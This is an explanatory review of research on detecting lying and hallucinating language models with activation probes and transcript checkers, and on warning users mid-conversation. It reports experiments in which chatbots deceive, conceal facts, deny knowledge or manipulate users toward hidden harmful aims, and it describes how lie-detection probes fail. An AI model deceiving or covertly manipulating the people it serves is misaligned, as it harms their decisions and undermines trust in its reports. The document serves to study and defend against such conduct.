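*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes a method that works word by word, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of an answer, as averaging does. Its probes are meant to detect invented details, whether or not the model is lying. To train them, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers and label each one as supported or not.

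These probes give a detail the score of its highest-scoring token, because the error often lies in a single token, such as the last digits of a year. If the tokens of an invented survey reference score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the reference scores 0.9, whereas averaging would give 0.3.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected invented details with an AUC of 0.87. A version that also slightly modifies the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine details, the version that modifies the model caught 72% of invented ones.

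The labelling system makes mistakes, which limits how far anyone can trust these figures. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, it found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

The probe can also interrupt the model while it is answering. Without monitoring, Llama attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it whenever a token's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but a threshold strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. A buyer might accept that loss for questions about damp, but probably not for a whole conversation.

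### Probes that work on one kind of lie and fail on another

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on lies that models tell for different reasons and about different things. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, using conversations that contain fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and then tested them on four of the benchmark's settings. The table gives AUCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each setting's own examples, using activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

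| What the model does | Probe a fifth of the way up | Probe two thirds of the way up | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies having dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

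The last column suggests that the activations contain the information, but that a probe trained on other lies reads the wrong part of them. Training on all three types of deception together was not the best choice in any setting, and no single type was best in every setting.

Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the poor scores. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the harmful-context questions for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels. They also found that one of the benchmark's models, trained to believe that its user is male, acted on that belief in only 49% of new situations, so it may not be lying when it denies the belief. But neither problem explains a score of 0.13, because random labelling errors push an AUC towards 0.5, and this probe consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truth.

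Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation with a small Gemma model. The standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.984 for models told to convince the user of something false to 0.374 for models that lied under pressure about facts they knew. The researchers trained 2,000 probes and concluded that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for less than 3%. So they wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth.

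The best single probe raised the average AUC over ten test sets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made those choices after seeing the results. They then created new test sets, one for each type of deception, and the specialised probe for a type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe specialised for it. A home buyer's checker could specialise in concealment, though it would then be weaker at detecting other tactics.

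### What a probe may be measuring instead

A salesman chatbot plays a role, and role-play shows how easily a probe can learn to detect the wrong thing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe the statement.

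Most of the earlier probes they tested seemed to work, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the standard probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", which had performed best of the probes on the secret-keeping models, fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The second test is the relevant one for the buyer, because the estate agent's chatbot has the same prompt whether it is describing the parking or denying the damp.

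One likely cause is that the probes measure obedience instead of truth. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong but obedient answers as more truthful. A probe trained on the same collection of conversations that Moustafa and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.03. This may also explain the strange result on dangerous knowledge. Safety training encourages a model to refuse such questions, so a probe that measures obedience would score a false denial as honest.

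Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions where the prompt forces the model to give the wrong answer. The obedient answer to these questions is false, so the probe can't use obedience as a substitute for truth. Its AUC was 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt. This result, from answers the models wrote themselves, supports Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a prompted character barely changes what a model represents as true. The new probe still needs testing in long conversations. Other confusions probably remain to be found, since on one Gemma model the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.17 on the role-play test.

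### Misleading truths and sincere errors

A probe for truth should not react when the chatbot says that the seller repainted the bedroom in March, because the model represents that statement as true. A probe for deceptive intent might react, since it learns from instructions rather than from whether statements are true. But it can also react to honest answers. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive considering buying aircraft asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The same probe could flag the estate agent's chatbot for admitting the damp.

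Evasion and concealment also seem harder to detect in practice. When *AgentDecept* included them alongside false statements, the detection rate at a 2% false positive rate dropped from 56.8% to 35.9%.

No lie detector can catch a sincere error, such as a chatbot unknowingly repeating a doctored survey. A clean result from a probe therefore suggests that the chatbot is not lying, but its claim may still be false. The token-level probes can catch some unintended falsehoods, but they may miss a false link between real details, such as a real surveyor and a survey they never carried out.

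### Speakers that outsiders cannot open

A probe needs the speaker's activations, which a buyer can't get from a chatbot on someone else's website. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares lie detectors for auditors with different levels of access. Auditors with more access can use the activations and the probabilities the model gave to its words, but obtaining either requires running the conversation through the speaker's model again.

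Asking unrelated questions requires less access to the model, but Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation after every question, which a sales website may not allow. They didn't test asking the questions one after another. Their detector also worked better with the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" than with its answers alone. In the role-played scenarios, the questions about lying gave an AUC of 0.85 with probabilities and 0.71 without them.

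When a model writes out its reasoning, that text is another source of evidence. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and answers of their secret-keeping models, and its balanced accuracy was 82%, far better than any probe's. But they had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which gave it an advantage. The buyer also probably wouldn't see the reasoning.

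A checker can also run the conversation through its own open model and probe that model's activations. *AgentDecept* did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini, so its 0.979 came from probing a different model's activations on Gemini's text. The token-level probes' AUC fell by only about 0.02 to 0.04 when they were applied to another model's text. They did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise that an unfamiliar detail is correct.

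Detecting deception from a transcript works when the model reading it can recognise the falsehood from the text or from its own knowledge. An agent's transcript may show what the agent found before misreporting it, but the buyer's transcript contains only the chatbot's account, not what the survey recorded. The company that hosts the chatbot's model could run a probe on that model's actual activations and send the score to the buyer's checker, but the buyer would then have to trust that company.

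## Warning the listener while the conversation is going on

Once a checker has reason to think that the chatbot is misleading the buyer, it has to warn the buyer. The warning could appear before the chatbot answers, next to the answer or some time later. An earlier warning leaves the buyer less time to rely on a false claim, but psychologists have found only partial support for the idea that sooner is better. They tested it long before chatbots were common, mostly with written reports and news stories.

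### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet where the fire may have started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the outset that it was empty. Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but people who had read about the paint and then the correction were more likely to mention the paint when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

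In a story about a fire, people drew as many false inferences when a false claim was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. They kept using the claim if it supplied a cause for the fire, but not if the story had mentioned it only in passing. Offering another plausible cause reduced their use of the claim more than simply denying it.

Suppose the buyer notices a musty smell in the back bedroom, and the chatbot replies that the flat has been closed up since the last tenants left. If the checker only points out that the tenants left yesterday, the buyer still has no explanation for the smell and may go back to blaming stale air. A better correction would add that the survey found damp in the bedroom wall.

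Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the warehouse experiment with 44 French speakers and again found the effect. They also discuss a 2019 experiment in which the control group read only the correction, worded so that it mentioned the paint and gas. That group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that read the false message. Perhaps the correction worked completely, or mentioning the paint was enough to make people think of it. A checker might therefore introduce a false claim by repeating it to a buyer who had missed it. This is less of a worry if the buyer has just read the claim, and other research suggests that a correction works best when it restates the myth.

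Warning people in advance helps only partly. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) told people in detail about the continued influence effect before they read anything. This reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Some false belief also seems to have remained after Costello and colleagues' corrections.

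### Correcting sooner or later

*The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions* (Garrett and Weeks, 2013) compared immediate and delayed corrections. In the experiment, 574 American adults read an accurate article about electronic health records, then a blog post with false claims about who could see the records, such as that employers and insurers had unrestricted access. One group saw the false statements marked in red, with a fact-check below the post. Another read the post unmarked, spent three minutes comparing pictures, and then read the same fact-check. The third group received no correction until the study was over.

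Participants then answered seven questions about who could access the records, which gave an accuracy score from 7 to 49. The immediate correction raised the average score by 5.2 points and the delayed one by 3.3. But the effect of the immediate correction depended on what people had thought of electronic records beforehand. These are the gains that Garrett and Weeks's statistical model implies for people with different opinions:

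| Opinion of electronic records, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) | Gain from immediate correction | Gain from delayed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 4.8 (the average) | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |

People who disliked electronic records had the most reason to accept the false claims, and the immediate correction did little for them. They didn't think of more counterarguments, but they trusted the fact-check less when it appeared beside the claims it disputed. Garrett and Weeks conclude that immediate correction is better only for people inclined to reject the false claim anyway, but in their model it also has a slight advantage for people with neutral opinions. The evidence that opinions mattered is also fairly weak, because it comes from a single topic and only just reached statistical significance.

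A buyer who loves the flat may resemble the people who disliked electronic records, because the buyer wants the chatbot's claim to be true. A red mark beside the claim might make this buyer suspicious of the checker.

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested how the timing of a correction affects what people retain. In two experiments with 2,683 participants, people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and others just after rating it. A week later, participants rated the headlines again without tags.

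Tags worked best when shown after the headline, reducing later mistakes about which headlines were true by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown with the headline. Tags shown before the headline reduced mistakes by 5.7% in one experiment and increased them by 6.6% in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag works as feedback if the reader has already judged the headline, and that people remember feedback well, especially when it surprises them.

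But most of the advantage of waiting came from the true headlines. For false ones, a tag afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points and a tag alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. A checker that flags only false claims would therefore gain little by waiting. To get most of the advantage, it would also have to confirm true claims, such as the one about the new boiler.

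These studies seem to disagree about timing partly because they use "immediate" and "delayed" differently. Garrett and Weeks's immediate correction appeared alongside the false claims, as did one of the three kinds of tag that Brashier and colleagues tested. Their most effective tag came seconds after the headline, much sooner than Garrett and Weeks's delayed fact-check. The studies also measured different things. Garrett and Weeks measured whether people accepted a detailed correction during the same session, Brashier and colleagues measured whether people remembered a one-word tag a week later, and Johnson and Seifert measured whether people still reasoned from a claim after its correction. Someone can accept a correction and later forget it, or remember it and still reason from the false claim.

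A live checker might therefore do best to wait until the buyer has read the answer and formed an impression, then give the correction along with the true explanation. Forgetting the correction hardly matters if the buyer makes an offer that afternoon, but if they take a week to decide, the checker should probably repeat it before they do. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) also compared warnings before, during and after false headlines, and likewise found that they helped only briefly.

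Unlike a headline, a chatbot can keep arguing for a claim after a correction. Researchers have more recently tested just-in-time warnings, which appear at the same time as a suspect statement, on people talking to a manipulative chatbot.

### Revealing tactics and hidden aims

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults ask an AI agent for advice. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and chose a topic from those they believed least and were least sure about. They then exchanged seven to ten messages with the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had instructed the agent to steer participants towards a harmful aim without revealing that aim. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

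Before each reply, the agent wrote a private plan. It could choose one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and one of five hidden incentives. The DISARM interface used these plans to warn 238 participants, while the other 250 had the same kind of conversation without warnings.

After the agent's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the incentive it served. They could also open a summary, designed like a nutrition label, that counted the tactics and incentives used so far.

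The researchers tested an earlier version on 12 people. The participants rarely used a side panel listing everything the agent had done, and some received the first notice before they had finished reading the reply it was about. So the researchers removed the panel and delayed the notice in the final version.

Belief in the statement the agent promoted rose by 15.3 points without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the warnings may have prevented anywhere from half of the shift to all of it. Warned participants also rated the agent's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0, and thought its advice was more biased. They were less inclined to follow the advice, though this difference was smaller than the difference in their judgments of the agent.

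At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. People who had been warned during the conversation still rated it lower than people who had only just learned of the manipulation. This suggests that warning people during the conversation has an advantage over telling them afterwards, but the earlier warnings were also more detailed, and the researchers didn't measure belief again after revealing the aim.

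Most warned participants didn't confront the agent. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 of their messages and found no resistance in 40.5%. Participants disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% and tried to change how the agent responded in 24.0%, for instance by asking for other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less shifted their beliefs more, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

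The main limitation is that the warnings came from the agent's own plans, so they were presumably almost always right. The estate agent won't give a buyer's checker the chatbot's plans. Two researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 78% reduction therefore shows what warnings might achieve if a checker could reliably detect tactics without seeing the plans.

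Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings help people tell manipulative agents from honest ones or would put them off honest ones too. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, and the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among the warned participants.

The effect may also be unusually large. The researchers chose statements that had produced large belief shifts in an earlier study, which left more for the warnings to prevent. The warnings revealed the agent's goal, and some participants may have moved their ratings the other way to avoid looking gullible.

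### Warnings from a barking dog

*AI Watchdog*, whose participants rarely flagged manipulative replies, also tested whether warnings affected people's choices. Its 150 participants used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the researchers had the chatbot use one of five techniques: flattering the participant, favouring a brand, claiming to have human experiences, slipping in a topic nobody had raised, or encouraging something harmful. After each, the participant chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel nearby in one plain sentence.

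The checker was a separate language model that read each exchange. When it detected a technique, an animated dog beside the chat barked, and a message appeared with the name of the suspected technique and a question to make the participant reflect. One group could dismiss this message, but another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups received prebunking, which means warning people about manipulation before they meet it. Both read a briefing on the five techniques, and one also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Each group, including the control group, had 30 people.

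| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that could be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissible warnings differed reliably from the control group. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, because forcing people to stop and think can reduce over-reliance on AI advice in one-off decisions. But the dog barked about 13 times in 28 exchanges, and participants could type anything to continue, so many may have begun replying without much thought.

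With groups of 30, averages can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance, so the gap between 53.7% and 63.0% doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning worse. The experiment was also too small to rank the four kinds of help. The prebunking groups came fairly close to differing reliably from the control group, and might have done so in a larger study.

No kind of help had a reliable effect on flagging, the researchers' main measure. The median participant in every group flagged nothing. Flagging may be a poor measure of what people noticed, since someone who has just seen the dog identify a technique has little reason to report it again. But people with dismissible warnings also didn't rate the conversation as more manipulative afterwards. They averaged 3.1 on a 7-point scale for the presence of manipulation, compared with 3.5 in the control group.

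That result is strange after a dozen alerts. Perhaps the warnings made people consider each choice more carefully without changing their opinion of the chatbot. Or any interruption may have made them pause, regardless of the message. Comparing these warnings with ones shown at random moments would help distinguish these explanations.

In the group that could dismiss warnings, the checker flagged about 8.7 of the ten planned manipulations and 4.1 of the other 18 exchanges. Two researchers who reviewed a sample found manipulation in only 2% of the exchanges that were supposed to be neutral, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false. Warnings from this imperfect checker still changed people's choices, which is encouraging, but a larger share of the alerts would be false with a more honest chatbot.

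Following a suggestion also wasn't always a mistake. The chatbot could flatter someone and then recommend a good museum, and turning it down would count as resisting manipulation. People would have accepted some of these suggestions without any manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the manipulation's effect the warnings removed. Comparing how often each group accepted the chatbot's neutral suggestions would help show whether the warnings made people more sceptical in general.

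A technique could still influence people who noticed it. Participants flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. They flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14%, but still followed the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time.

### A vibration at each false claim

DISARM and the dog warned people about how the chatbot was influencing them. *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested warnings about particular false claims. Its device, Fact-Nudger, is a smartwatch that vibrates when someone makes a false claim and briefly displays an explanation, much like the earlier Factually prototype. Thirty-four university staff and students watched two sets of eight short videos, one set with the watch and one without. The researchers simulated the fact-checking. They already knew which claims were false and had programmed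 the watch to vibrate when each one occurred.

The videos made claims about everyday subjects such as health and technology, including that a man had built an electric car that ran on radio waves. Participants rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) before and after watching. Average belief in the false claims started at 3.61, then fell to 2.38 with the watch and rose to 3.92 without it. Average belief in true claims rose to about 5 either way. Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims, was therefore about 2.6 points with the watch and 1.1 without.

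Participants had just read on the watch that these claims were false, so the main result shows mostly that they believed the watch. To see what happened when it was wrong, Gupta and colleagues planned one or two errors per set of videos. The watch sometimes vibrated at a true claim and sometimes stayed still at a false one. The changes in belief, read from their chart, were roughly these:

| | Watch vibrated | Watch stayed still |
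|---|---|---|
| True claim | −1 | +1.5 |
| False claim | −1.5 | Slightly above 0 |

A wrong alert made people doubt a true claim that they would otherwise have come to believe. The paper's abstract describes missed alerts as causing over-reliance too, but the results don't clearly support this. People whose watch missed a false claim believed it about as much as they would have with no watch. If they had taken the watch's silence as confirmation, their belief should have risen more. But the study had only 14 missed alerts, so it could have failed to detect a modest effect. Brashier and colleagues cite other research in which tagging some headlines as false made people more likely to believe the untagged ones.

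A wrong alert moved belief about 2.5 points away from the truth (from +1.5 to −1), and a correct alert moved it about 1.8 points towards the truth (from +0.3 without the watch to −1.5). At those sizes, alerts bring people closer to the truth on average only if at least 58% of them are correct. The watch met this standard easily because nearly half of the claims in the videos were false. The checker in the earlier example would not meet it. That checker is right 87.5% of the time, but because the chatbot makes only 4 false claims in 40, just 44% of the alerts would be correct. These are rough figures from a small study, but they suggest that a checker can be quite accurate and still leave people worse informed.

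People could catch the watch's mistakes only when they knew the subject. One participant with a background in physics noticed that it hadn't reacted to the radio-powered car and wondered why. Others admitted to waiting for a vibration before judging a claim. The researchers hadn't told participants how accurate the watch was, and several participants wanted links to sources to check its verdicts.

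Gupta and colleagues also report that the watch encouraged people to verify claims. Participants performed about ten verification actions, such as pausing the video or searching the web, with the watch and about five without it. But the researchers counted each glance at the watch as verification, which may account for much of the increase. Participants spent no more time on the videos with the watch and reported no more mental effort.

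The study had few participants, and its main tests treat several ratings by the same person as if they came from different people. However, a further analysis that accounted for these repeated ratings also found a large effect. A more serious limitation is that the simulated checker recognized every word correctly and needed no time to find evidence, whereas the real systems discussed earlier take seconds or more.

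The participants were also sitting in front of a screen with little else to do, while someone in a conversation has to listen and respond. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard corrections while driving in a simulator. A single correction had no effect, but repeating it helped.

### Whether to name the claim, the tactic or the motive

The three experiments measured different outcomes, so DISARM's 78% reduction doesn't show that it works better than the dog or the watch. They also tested different kinds of warning:

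| | DISARM | AI Watchdog | Fact-Nudger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the warning identifies | Tactic and hidden motive | Tactic | False claim |
| Source of the warning | The speaker's own plans | A model reading the conversation | Alerts programmed in advance |
| What people were exposed to | A manipulative adviser | A chatbot with planned manipulation | True and false claims in videos |
| Main benefit | Less belief shift | Fewer steered suggestions followed | Less belief in false claims |

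A warning about a claim is the most useful kind for a buyer who wants to know whether the flat is damp. It can replace the false claim with a true one, which Johnson and Seifert's results support, and the buyer can check it against the survey. But it needs evidence, and it doesn't help with true but misleading statements such as the answer about the repainted bedroom.

A warning about tactics might flag that answer, since it is based on signs that the chatbot is steering the buyer. It requires only the conversation, so it could work on almost any website. But honest people also use flattery and appeal to experts, and a buyer warned about pressure still doesn't know what the survey found. The warning may be enough to make someone compare two hotels when prices and reviews are easy to find, but it is less useful to a buyer who has no way of finding out about the damp.

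Revealing a motive can help when the listener doesn't suspect one. DISARM's participants had asked for advice from what seemed to be a neutral assistant, so they didn't know about its hidden aim. A buyer already knows that an estate agent wants to sell the flat, so a reminder may have little effect. In a shopping experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, labelling products as "Sponsored" didn't reliably reduce a chatbot's influence over what people chose. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made some people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. DISARM may have done better because it also pointed out and explained the manipulative phrases, but the experiment didn't test its parts separately.

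A checker could combine these warnings. When the chatbot mentions the fresh paint, the checker could tell the buyer that the survey found damp in that bedroom and that the chatbot left this out. That would correct the buyer's belief, expose the omission and give the buyer something to look up. If the checker didn't have the survey, it could point out that the chatbot hasn't answered the question about damp and suggest asking for the survey. Such specific warnings seem more useful than a general warning about manipulation, though these experiments didn't test this.

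The speakers in these experiments also did little to defend themselves against the warnings. The researchers had told the agent in the DISARM experiment to back off when participants resisted, the Paris chatbot followed a schedule, and the videos couldn't respond. But an estate agent's chatbot could answer a warning by telling the buyer that the survey is out of date or that the checker often makes mistakes. The buyer would then have to decide which system to believe, with little help from a tag or a vibration.

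## Correcting by argument: debunking dialogues, opposing systems and self-correction

A checker that can hold a conversation can answer objections as well as show a tag. If the estate agent's chatbot tells the buyer that the survey is out of date, for example, the checker can respond. Researchers have studied three kinds of correction by argument. In a debunking dialogue, a model tries to talk someone out of a false belief. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In self-correction, the chatbot that made a false statement takes it back. Only the debate experiments tested correction while another model was still arguing for the falsehood; the others tested it afterwards.

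### Talking people out of a belief

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. Those who rated it at 50 or above then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The control group discussed something unrelated.

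Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended with belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original level of belief. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that less than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. A correction that gives people facts may last longer than an argument about policy, though the two studies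 differ in many other ways.

The researchers have since corrected the study. Its public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, describes a September 2026 update that reduced the number of participants in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The revised summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The point figures above come from the original version, so the corrected ones may differ somewhat.

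GPT-4 Turbo's arguments were also nearly always accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a page of scientists' comments on the study.

These participants had picked up their beliefs elsewhere, and only they defended the theory during the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to the buyer's situation by having one model correct people whom another had just misled, but the misleading model was no longer part of the conversation.

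### Which part of the conversation does the work

The effect might have come from the facts, from the model's patience and friendliness, or from people's respect for a machine that seems neutral. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 1,290 people and changed one feature at a time. These are the main versions:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
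|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original. The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality might still have a smaller effect.

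When instructed to argue without evidence, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

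In a second experiment with 903 people, this time using GPT-5.2, the full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and an unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. Among participants who instead received a single message answering their particular reasons, belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to about 100%.

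This is useful for a live checker, because a buyer who is already in one conversation is unlikely to want a second, eight-minute one. A single message that answers the buyer's own reason for thinking the flat is dry might have most of the effect. The checker can also be open about trying to change the buyer's mind.

But if evidence is what persuades people, a checker without the survey is in much the same position as the model that had to argue without facts. It can warn that the chatbot may be wrong but can offer little evidence. Models have more to offer against conspiracy theories, because they learn a great deal about them in training.

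Whether people know they are talking to an AI system seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. People who trust AI change their minds more, but when Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments, belief among people with fairly low trust still fell by nearly 11 points more than in their control groups.

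### A corrected belief is not a skill

A buyer who learns that one chatbot lied about damp will probably come across others. The correction would be more useful if it also taught the buyer to recognise later false claims, but so far there is little evidence that it does.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own. The chatbot argued for the correct verdict, and the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong.

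Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fabrications. Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's help may have weakened people's own abilities.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that people learned nothing. No comparison group did the same sessions without the chatbot, so the decline could be due to boredom or tiredness. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of skill. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. This is consistent with a large decline, a small decline or no change, but not with a substantial improvement.

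Some conversations may have taught more than others. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on the unaided tests at the start of sessions, while those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to do worse. These are correlations in a small group, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always asked questions first. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. One photograph showed Singapore's president with Ukraine's, but the caption identified the visitor as New Zealand's prime minister. The chatbot led people through the picture, the source and the evidence in five steps before it gave a verdict. Other groups received links to sources,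 a written explanation or no help.

The chatbot improved people's accuracy by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects in the 2024 conspiracy experiments were 0.8 and 1.15 standard deviations. Links and written explanations produced no reliable improvement. All three made people slightly less willing to share the false items.

The contrast with the conspiracy studies may partly reflect what participants believed at the start. Everyone in those studies already believed the theory, often firmly, so there was a large error to correct, whereas many people in the three-country study had presumably judged the captions correctly to begin with. Jaidka and colleagues also call their outcome discernment, but they averaged accuracy over all the items a person judged, so general suspicion would raise the score if most of those items were false.

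A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone. The researchers describe a decline relative to the group that received no help, but the pooled estimate, 0.10 points, could be due to chance. The Indian results show a clearer drop under one of the two methods of calculating it. Participants had only one session of guided questions, so longer training might work better. For now, it seems safest to assume the buyer will need a checker again next time.

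### Two models and a less informed judge

In a debate, one side corrects a false claim while the other is still defending it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, the model arguing for the truth should usually win, even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

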